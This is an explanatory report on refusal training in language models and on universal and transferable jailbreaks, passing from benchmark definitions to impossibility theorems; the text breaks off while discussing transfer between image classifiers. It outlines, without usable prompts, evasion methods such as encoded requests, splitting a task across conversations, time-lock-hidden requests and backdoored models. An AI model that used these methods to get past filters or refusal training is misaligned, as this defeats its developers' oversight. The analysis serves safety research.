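# Universal and transferable attacks on AI refusal training, and whether refusal can be made robust

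## What refusal training does and what the claim about universal attacks says

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Refusal training is the part of a model's training that makes it decline requests its developer classes as harmful, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer these models to the public train them this way. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Users and researchers have kept finding jailbreaks since the first chatbots of this kind appeared, and some work on many requests or on several models. Whether developers can make refusal robust is still disputed, partly because people use the phrase "universal jailbreak" for different things.

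### How a model comes to refuse

A developer begins with a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) are random. In pretraining, the developer adjusts those weights over a very large body of text until the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. Pretraining is not designed to teach refusal. The text includes chemistry manuals and crime novels, and a model that has only been pretrained will continue a question about poisons with whatever text would probably come next.

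The simplest way to teach refusal is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects requests, writes the desired response to each, with refusals for the harmful ones, and continues training the model on these pairs. Each pair with a refusal shifts the weights so that the model is more likely to refuse that request and similar ones. The developer does not directly control how far this effect extends to other requests and can only find out by testing.

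Reinforcement learning from preferences goes further, because nobody has to write the ideal answer. The model produces several answers to one request, and human raters, or another model applying written principles, mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjusts the language model towards answers that earn a high reward. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, had an objective of roughly this form:

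maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x. The middle term penalizes the model π more the further it moves from π₀, the model before this stage, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text z. Only r accounts for harmlessness. The other two terms keep the model close to what it was before, which keeps it fluent and useful but also preserves behaviors unrelated to safety.

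A newer method trains the model to reason about a written policy. OpenAI researchers described a version in 2024 called deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of the developer's rules and practises working through them before it answers, so that it can apply them to cases its training examples didn't cover. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers use the method to make models follow their instructions more reliably. They also write that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the extra deliberation gives them more chance to notice a suspicious framing.

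Developers combine these methods. They also train models to answer harmless requests, because a model that refuses them (over-refusal) is of little use. In a commercial product, the trained model is one layer of a safeguard stack that also includes classifiers (separate detectors that flag or block harmful exchanges), monitoring, and account measures.

This training changes only the weights of the model being trained. A new model built from scratch starts from random weights, so it has none of the old model's refusals. The developer can reuse its example refusals, preference judgements, policy and collection of known jailbreaks, but has to repeat the training and testing. A release made by further training an earlier model does start with that model's refusals. Fresh pretraining text may well include transcripts of older chatbots refusing requests, and a new model may imitate them, but the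 developer doesn't control which requests the imitation covers.

"Refusal generalises" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests that look unlike anything in its refusal training, or that refusal carries over to the next model. A model trained from scratch inherits no refusals in its weights, so only the training recipe can carry over. Whether an old recipe is enough for a new model depends largely on the first kind of generalisation, because a more capable model can understand kinds of input that its predecessor could not, and the old examples may not cover them.

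### Two early explanations of why refusal fails

The best-known account of these failures is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which dates from the first months of GPT-4. It proposes two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because the same model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text, so the model may give an unsafe answer instead. Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, citing the InstructGPT formula, which explicitly trades off the reward against the other terms. They concluded that a larger model trained the same way would have the same weakness.

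Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does. A model may learn from pretraining to read an obscure encoding and follow instructions written in it, and then carry out a harmful request in that encoding because no refusal example used it. *Jailbroken* shows that greater capability can make this worse. On one kind of encoded request, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 3% of the time, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not make sense of the input. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers 34% of the time.

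The team ran experiments that were fairly large for their time, trying 30 methods, including an unmodified control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tested each method with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system), and labelled the outputs by hand. They then ran the three strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with another 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. To test the competing-objectives idea, they replaced the key wording of one attack with something neutral, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Reversing the instructions in another attack cut its success rate from 25% to zero. This is decent evidence that the wording worked for the reason they gave, but it is indirect, as they acknowledged, because they could not inspect the models or their training data.

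Developers can train a model to resist one style of attack and still leave it open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the set, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. Yet for every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

Researchers still use both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the second, describing safety training as based on limited data and prone to overfitting to the patterns in it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and noting that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. That caution seems right, because the two ideas explain why a trained model might have gaps but not how many must remain after a determined effort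 to close them. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, some safeguards have improved because of companies' effort and investment, not model capability. This fits the 2023 prediction that scale alone would not help. But much of that investment went into classifiers, so better-defended products do not show that refusal training itself has overcome either problem.

### Measuring an attack

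The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of tested harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful answers obtained ÷ requests tried with the attack

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as a success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried to reproduce published attacks for an industry benchmark and sometimes could not match the reported rates, partly, they say, because there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, others count a substantive attempt, and others require that the answer actually achieve the harmful purpose. A vague reply that would help nobody therefore counts as a success under the loosest definition but not the strictest. *Jailbroken* counted on-topic answers without grading their accuracy.

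An attack success rate also means little without a baseline. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) each request both in plain form and inside various known attacks. Across all eleven hazard categories, the attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content, where the attacks did slightly worse than plain requests. These figures are rough because the automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and labeled 16.4% of unsafe ones safe.

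The attacker's access also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has some inside information or special access, such as a classifier's score for each message. A white-box success rate is weak evidence of what someone who can only chat with a model could do, unless the attack also works on other models.

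An attack is transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A persistent attack still works after the developer updates or replaces the model. Persistence can resemble transfer from the old model to the new one, but it is harder to achieve because the developer has often seen the attack and trained the new model against it.

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. How much a test shows about robustness depends heavily on whether it allowed such attacks. The MLCommons benchmark uses single prompts fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues allow scripted follow-up messages but exclude any method that searches by watching the target's replies, and they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. *Jailbroken* roughly approximated an adaptive attack by counting a request as broken if any one of 28 ready-made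 attacks worked on it. Withstanding a fixed list of attacks is evidence of robustness, but weaker evidence than withstanding people who are studying the system.

### How many requests make an attack "universal"

A universal attack is one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber, with 72 requests in each.

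The technical report is slightly inconsistent about the threshold for a universal attack. In its results section the threshold is "greater than 75%" of the 72 requests, but in its methods section it is "at least 75%". An attack that succeeds on exactly 54 requests, or 75%, is therefore universal only under the methods section's wording. This is unlikely to affect the rankings.

The grading matters more, because it misses many real successes. An answer counts only if automated graders score it at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 for how much of the expected harmful content it contains. Compared with human labels, this procedure counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of true successes. If the misses fell evenly, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would register about 55 successes, just above the 75% threshold, so an attack would need a true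 success rate of roughly 98% to qualify. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, even a perfect attack would register only about 48 successes and would not qualify. The misses can't be that even, since the team did record universal jailbreaks in biology on one older model. Still, the true success rate needed is probably well above 75%, which makes a count of zero universal jailbreaks weaker evidence of safety.

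Anthropic describes universal jailbreaks more loosely. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes one as getting past the safeguards "very broadly" and so opening up many different cyber capabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a universal jailbreak "unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors", while a narrow one unblocks a specific behavior. An earlier description of Anthropic's classifiers refers to "consistent attack strategies that work across many queries". None of these descriptions gives a number. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks treats universality as a matter of degree, making it one of four scores that add up to a rating. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

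The company has also used a much stricter test. VentureBeat reported that participants in its public challenge in February 2025 had to use a single jailbreak to beat all eight levels, each of which concerned chemical weapons.

Two hypothetical attacks show how the choice of definition changes the result. The first gets through seven of eight levels, or 87.5%, which meets FAR.AI's percentage but fails the 2025 challenge. The second succeeds on exactly half the requests in each of FAR.AI's five domains, producing 180 harmful answers out of 360. It is universal in none of the domains, even though it works across many queries and a malicious user might well prefer it to an attack that gets 55 cyber requests and nothing else. So "nobody has found a universal jailbreak" can be true on one definition and false on another for the same system. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*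 describes a dispute of this sort, in which a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch and the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

The meaning of a universal attack also depends on what it was tested against. FAR.AI tested commercial products through their providers' interfaces, so its results reflect all of each product's safeguards together. The MLCommons figures come from open-weight models and are closer to measuring refusal training alone.

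### Two claims that sound alike

People who say that jailbreaks are inevitable may have either of two claims in mind:

- For every system, some input breaks it.
- Some single input breaks every system.

The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some". If B(x, s) means "input x breaks system s", the first claim is ∀s ∃x B(x, s), or every system has some input that breaks it. The second is ∃x ∀s B(x, s), or some single input breaks every system. The second claim implies the first but not the other way around, just as every lock can have a key without there being a master key.

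Suppose someone tries two attacks, P and Q, on three models, using the same four harmful requests each time. "Yes" means the attack obtained a harmful answer.

| Attack | Model | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P | B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| P | C | no | no | no | no |
| Q | A | no | no | yes | no |
| Q | B | no | no | no | no |
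| Q | C | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each row shows how universal an attack is on one model. P succeeds on 100% of requests on model A, 75% on B and none on C. Q succeeds on 25% on A, none on B and 100% on C. Comparing rows for the same attack shows how well it transfers. If P was found on model A, it transfers well to B but not at all to C. If Q was found on model C, it transfers to A for only one request.

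If the threshold for universality is "at least 75%", P is universal on models A and B, and Q is universal on C. Each model has a universal attack, so the first claim is true of these three models. The second claim is false if P and Q are the only possible inputs, because neither is universal on all three. If the threshold is "more than 75%", neither attack is universal on B, so both claims are false. If the threshold is "any harmful answer at all", the first claim is true again, but the second is still false because P produces no harmful answers from C and Q produces none from B.

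P succeeds in 7 of the table's 12 cases, or 58%, but this average isn't representative of any of the three models. An attacker who can choose the better attack for each request succeeds in 11 of the 12.

The 2023 data show the same pattern. One prompt that had circulated on a public website succeeded on 97% of the 32 curated requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3. The strongest combined attack succeeded on 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, which makes it both universal and transferable between two developers' models, but Wei and colleagues report that it did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. If an attack counts as universal when it succeeds on at least 75% of requests, each of the three models had a universal attack, but none of the tested attacks was universal on all three. The public prompt failed on Claude apparently because Claude had learned to refuse that kind of role-play,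 which is a success for refusal training. The combined attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not follow the attack's instructions, so that failure does not count as a success for refusal training.

People often quote evidence for one claim as if it supported the other. *State of Jailbreaks* describes all current safeguards as "still vulnerable", to degrees that vary with the domain, the provider and the attacker's access. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that every safeguard in the industry is open to non-universal jailbreaks, and that it suspects perfect resistance is not currently possible for anyone. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it was arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not force a product off the market, but the FAR.AI talk points to the same conclusion. *State of Jailbreaks* and Anthropic's statement support the first claim for current systems, if a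 successful attack means getting any harmful answer at all, but neither is evidence that a universal attack exists.

If only the first claim is true, an attacker has to find a separate attack for each system, and a developer can gain a lot by making that search slow and expensive, even if some attacks still succeed. If the second were true, a single leaked input would get past refusal training in every system, including those whose developers had done careful work.

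The first claim, that every system can be broken, is false as stated because a system that refuses everything has no jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues warn that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", and recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. Anyone making the claim must therefore limit it to systems that still answer ordinary requests, and say how useful those systems must remain.

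## Mathematical arguments that a breaking input must exist

A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text (a token) a probability and then picking one. The usual formula for turning the network's raw scores into probabilities never produces zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text, however harmful, has some chance of appearing, though that chance can be tiny. An input that raised the probability of each token in a 200-token answer from 0.001 to 0.99 would raise the probability of the whole answer from 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ to about 13%.

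A non-zero probability of harmful output is therefore not enough to prove that a breaking input exists, because we also need to know how far an input can raise that probability. A model that ignores its input could give every text a non-zero probability and write a harmful sentence once in every billion, yet no input would break it. A proof that a breaking input must exist needs a further assumption about how the model responds to its input.

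### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, supply such an assumption. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a weighted mix of two others:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₊ is a well-behaved component and P₋ an ill-behaved one. The intuition is that courteous and abusive training text tend to come from different sources, and a model that has learned from both can continue either. Refusal training makes the ill-behaved component less likely to surface but may not remove it.

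The theorem also needs a way to measure behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on the behaviour in question. Four quantities then matter:

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed anything. It is a pure number between 0 and 1.
- β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart, in natural-logarithm units per sentence. Each new sentence drawn from P₋ must, on average, favour P₋ over P₊ by more than this amount. (Formally, β is a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the components, averaged over text that P₋ has produced so far.)
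- γ is a score between −1 and 0. The ill-behaved component's expected score must stay at or below γ after every possible prompt.
- ε is a gap on the same score scale. It sets how close to γ the attacked model has to come.

If these conditions hold, Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. The guaranteed prompt has a length, in sentences, of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

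The proof is mostly Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing in the ill-behaved way are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is much likelier under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the odds towards bad behaviour. Over n sentences drawn from P₋, the average logarithm of the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) exceeds βn. At least one sequence must have a log ratio no smaller than this average, and that sequence is the breaking prompt. It needs about (1/β) log(1/α) sentences to bring the odds to even. The other two terms account for the extra text needed to shift the odds further, until the score is within ε of the ill-behaved component's.

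Take β = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁶. With natural logarithms the bracket is 13.8 + 4.6 + 1.4 = 19.8, and dividing by 0.5 gives about 40 sentences. About 28 of them bring the odds to even, and the other 12 do the rest. If training makes the bad component a million times rarer, so that α = 10⁻¹², the bound rises only to about 67. It doesn't even double, because α enters through its logarithm. β matters much more, as the same calculation shows for other values:

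| Weight of bad component (α) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 40 sentences | 20 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 67 sentences | 34 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

β = 0.5 is only an illustration. On models from Meta's LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Those ranges, with ε = 0.01, give bounds of roughly one to seven sentences.

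The result extends to some common defences. If the developer places a fixed safety instruction before the user's text, the prompt guaranteed to break the model grows by an estimated 1.5 to 3 sentences for each sentence of the instruction, plus a smaller term. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies become part of the text it reads and make bad behaviour less likely, so the user has to supply more text. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the guaranteed prompt. At β = 0.5, generating a thousand answers to every request adds only about 14 sentences.

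Excluding unlikely tokens when the model writes, as many systems do, does not help much either. Wolf and colleagues point out that their prompt moves the whole model towards the ill-behaved component, so the bad continuation becomes one of the likely ones.

### Whether real models meet the conditions

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of others, so splitting a model into components requires no special assumption. The argument does need to assume that the ill-behaved component has a fixed weight α and stays bad whatever the prompt. This amounts to assuming that the unprompted model has at least probability α of falling into bad behaviour and staying there.

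Suppose a model's next sentence is harmful with probability at most 1%, no matter what text comes before. Seven harmful sentences in a row have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴, which is below an α of 10⁻¹², and a long enough run falls below any positive α. So no fixed α describes a persistently harmful component of this model, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour that the model has a "finite probability" of showing, which makes the result sound broader than the theorem is. The theorem shows what follows if training doesn't produce a model that keeps returning to refusal in this way, but not whether training can produce one.

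The experiments suggest that at least one model of the time was not like that. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in for P₋. When they gave the original chat model text sampled from the copy, its behaviour deteriorated at about the rate the theory predicts, with the midpoint of the change at about three sentences. Partway through, some of its answers were bad and others were attempts to avoid bad behaviour, as expected from a mixture. A safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

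This supports the mechanism reasonably well but does not demonstrate it for refusal. The stand-in is a separately trained model, because nobody knows how to extract a true component. The reported behaviours were "agreeableness" and opposition to immigration, and getting a model to voice an unpleasant opinion is easier than getting it to give accurate instructions for something dangerous. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while a useful harmful answer may be pages long.

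The little evidence available suggests that refusal training increases distinguishability. On the same two behaviours, the estimated β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version that had only been pretrained. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training has this effect. If they are right, training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to elicit. Suppose training cuts α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² but raises β from 1 to 5. The bound then falls from about 20 sentences to about 7, so training has made the model worse by this measure.

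The components may also become harder to tell apart as the prompt gets longer. The theorem still holds if β declines gradually, but the required prompt length changes. If β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences, the required length grows with the square of the bracketed term in the formula. In the worked example, making the bad component a million times rarer then nearly triples the required length.

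A limit on input length can remove the guarantee, as Wolf and colleagues note. With β = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and a limit of 30 sentences, the theorem guarantees nothing once α falls below about one in 8,000. With a limit of 1,000 sentences, α would have to fall below roughly 10⁻²¹⁴. Developers now sell models that accept whole books, so this offers little reassurance. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest breaking prompt, so a breaking prompt may still fit within a limit too short for the theorem to guarantee one.

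If the conditions hold, the prompt would probably be close to universal on the model it was built for. It moves the model to a component that behaves badly after any prompt, so an attacker could add enough extra text to outweigh any effect the next request has on the odds. But P₋ and P₊ are components of one particular model, and the theorem doesn't imply that the same prompt would move the odds in another.

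### Filters that judge text by its meaning

The mixture theorem concerns a model with fixed weights and no outside safeguards. Developers can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that judges text by its meaning can't reliably block harmful text either.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with requests and answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden based on its behaviour. They accept that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

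A bigger gap between Rice's theorem and filtering is that a filter can be safe without being right about every program. It can reject every program it can't verify, although this means rejecting a lot of harmless code. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes, but not one whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs.

Their next result does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer when a user asks, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, provided the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every output or none.

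For example, suppose there are four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. Some code turns D into A, so A might be an encoded D and the filter has to forbid it. Other codes turn D into B or C, so the filter has to forbid those too, and no output is allowed.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is strong because it counts codes that no attacker would bother with. For example, a private codebook could make a remark about the weather stand for a recipe, but the reader would already need the recipe in the codebook and would learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues concede that an attacker would normally need a code that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Encryption is such a code, and the argument is strong there because a filter without the key can't read the text. A filter could still block anything that looks encrypted, but it would also block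 some legitimate uses.

Another obstacle in 2023 was that models often made mistakes in following such instructions, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to remove it. Their strict result does not cover filters that read the request together with the answer, or filters that read the model's internal state.

The paper's other main argument is that a user can split a forbidden task into permitted parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation, and assemble the results. This works against any filter that checks one exchange at a time, however accurately, because no single exchange contains the whole task. The argument assumes that the user knows how to divide the task and put the parts together. In the extreme case, where the parts are single letters of the alphabet, the attack is useless because a user who knows how to arrange them into a harmful document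 already has the document.

At the opposite extreme, suppose a system can give only two different answers. If the user can instruct it which hidden fact should determine the answer, each answer carries one bit of information, so extracting a text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 separate queries. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that output filtering alone is secure only if it permits a single output. This is mathematically correct, but the threat looks weaker in practice because monitoring can catch 8,000 peculiar queries from one account. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, which seems sensible.

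Splitting a task is also not quite a jailbreak, because the model gives only help that it was built to give. A model could refuse every request that its developer classes as harmful and still contribute to harm by helping with the parts of a split task. The argument therefore shows a limit on what refusal can achieve, but it does not show that a breaking input exists.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

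*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how a harmful request could be hidden in a prompt that looks entirely ordinary, so blocking anything that looks like a code would not stop it. The paper's main result depends on a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve.

The classic puzzle asks for r raised to the power 2ᵗ, modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square t times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, using more machines doesn't speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times to reach 16. The maker, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, can reduce the exponent 1,024 modulo 60 to get 4, then compute 2⁴ = 16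 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. The result looks like random digits. The attacker then runs a program that writes innocent prompts, using these digits instead of random ones to choose the wording. The finished prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

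Ball and colleagues state this in Theorem 1 for any source of innocent prompts, provided the prompts are varied enough and time-lock puzzles exist. The filter can be trained by querying the model, but it can't see the model's weights when in use. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability.

They prove that no fast external prompt filter can protect certain models, but the proof relies on a model they designed, and they accept that this example may be "contrived". They don't prove the same of any model on sale. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim that every system has a breaking input.

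They answer this objection by pointing to the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than 60 million dollars by exploiting a flaw people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the result, but it isn't evidence about how often ordinary training produces a model that searches its input for hidden puzzles.

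The assumption that the filter is much faster than the model is more realistic, because developers want filters that use little compute. Ball and colleagues ask who would make sure that a filter as powerful as the model was itself safe, and why developers wouldn't use it in place of the model. But developers can also use a detector that reads the model's activations, which reuses computation the model has already done and isn't external in the theorem's sense. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model's internals.

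The argument also has a gap on the output side. The hidden request gets past the prompt filter, but the model in the construction answers in plain text, so an output filter can block the answer if it is a recognisable set of weapon instructions.

Ball and colleagues treat output filters separately, in Theorem 4. For every model they construct another, with a similar running time, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The theorem relies on a special definition of harm, in which an "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult while running determines whether an output is harmful. The oracle stands for how events would turn out in the world. Ball and colleagues say that if harmful outputs are easy to recognise, output filters are easy to build. Their example of harm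 that is hard to recognise is a complicated business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. Any filter may well miss that kind of harm, but most of the requests that refusal training targets are for things an expert would recognise immediately.

Their remaining theorems either strengthen the filter or change its powers. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter running in polynomial time (the usual standard of feasible computation) can detect the harmful prompts, and the proof no longer needs time-lock puzzles. Such a model has a back door, whether deliberate or accidental. Another result, based on schemes for watermarking text, shows that allowing the filter to rewrite prompts doesn't help if the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

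### Systems with no breaking input

A system that refuses everything has no breaking input, and each theorem accounts for this case differently. In the mixture theorem, such a system has no ill-behaved component, so α is zero and the bound is infinite. In Glukhov and colleagues' argument, the system has only one output, so it can't convey any information. Ball and colleagues explicitly exclude it by requiring the filter to let innocent prompts through.

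A less extreme and slightly useful counterexample is a system described by Glukhov and colleagues that accepts only requests from a short approved list. If its answers are deterministic, the developer can replace the model with a lookup table and check every entry by hand. A list of 100 requests has only 100 answers to check, whereas free text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Because users can't give the lookup table instructions, it is secure but much less useful than a language model.

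These examples are trivial, but they refute any claim that safe systems can't exist. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) comes close to making that claim. It argues that alignment through machine learning is logically impossible, and one of its theorems is that safe policies have "measure zero", which means that a randomly chosen setting of a network's weights has no chance of being safe. Yao's proof sketch relies on the fact that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is infinitely thin. This doesn't make the safe region thin, just as a disc has area even though its edge has none.

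A network that strongly prefers refusal on every input it can accept will still refuse after a small enough change to its weights, because there are only finitely many inputs of limited length. The safe settings around that network therefore fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. That standard of safety is looser than the theorem's, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, but a small percentage doesn't support a claim of exactly zero either. The paper also argues that checking safety is computationally intractable in the worst case, which is more plausible. But a developer needs only one network that it can check, not a method that can check every conceivable network.

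The theorems therefore concern systems that are both general and useful. They don't show how much usefulness a system must give up to become more robust. Many systems lie between the lookup table and the open-ended chatbot, such as one that answers freely about cooking and refuses all chemistry, and none of the proofs shows where in that range a breaking input becomes unavoidable. Only measurement can show how many harmless requests a real defence refuses.

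A proof can also restrict the attack and leave the system general. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several randomly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM came with the first formal certificate of robustness to jailbreaks. The certificate assumes that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes only that such changes usually stop the attack.

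Suppose an altered copy of the attack still works with probability 0.2, independently of the other copies. With eleven copies, the attack works on a majority of them about 1.2% of the time. A guarantee of this type doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because it covers only attacks that small changes to the text disrupt. An attack that relies on the meaning of ordinary sentences may survive a few misspellings, and then the certificate gives no protection. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* itself lists manipulation over several turns of conversation as a separate threat.

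### Existence and the cost of search

Knowing that a breaking input exists doesn't help an attacker much, because there are too many possible prompts to try one by one. If a sentence has 15 tokens, a prompt of 40 sentences has 600, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10²⁸¹⁹ possible prompts of that length.

Blind search is the attacker's worst case. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work as breaking prompts if the components meet a further condition on how much the evidence varies from one text to another. With the values measured for agreeableness, five sentences would be enough for a 90% chance of success. An attacker who can sample from the ill-behaved component would therefore need few attempts. However, that component is hard to obtain. The experiments used a fine-tuned copy as a substitute, but making one requires the model's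 weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it. Someone who can only chat with a commercial product has neither the component nor, in most cases, a good copy.

The number of breaking inputs is also a poor guide to the difficulty. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, one would be the longest, and an attacker could make a longer one by adding harmless text that the model ignores. The proof assumes that the model does ignore the added text and that inputs can be any length. Even then, these prompts may all be one trick with different padding, and a developer could remove most of them at once by training the model against that trick.

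A message encrypted with a 128-bit key can be secure even though a key that opens it exists and an attacker could in principle try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Its security depends on how much work it takes to find the key. Cryptographers' assumptions about that difficulty have survived decades of attempts to refute them, but refusal training has no equivalent assumptions to rely on. The mixture theorem bounds the length of a breaking prompt, and the filtering theorems show that certain filters would miss certain inputs, but neither gives a minimum amount of work for finding an input that breaks an ordinary commercial system. As far as these proofs go, finding one could take anywhere from an afternoon to more time and computing power than any attacker has.

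## Laboratory experiments on transfer between models

Someone attacking a commercial language model usually can't see its weights, but can download an open-weight model and look for a jailbreak there. If that jailbreak also works on the commercial model, the attacker avoids most of the work of searching the commercial model for one. Researchers have measured how often attacks transfer between models since 2013. They began with image classifiers, then tested programs that play the board game Go, and have tested language models since 2023.

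### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into fixed classes, such as "car" or "ostrich". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make a classifier mislabel any picture they tried by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They then tested adversarial examples made to fool one network on other networks they had trained separately.

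In tests on six classifiers of handwritten digits, a second classifier mislabelled between 2% and 87.1% of the digits altered to fool the first. The highest rate came from a pair of simple linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. Some of the figures in between overstate the transfer. One classifier mislabelled 22.7% of the digits altered to fool another, but it already mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

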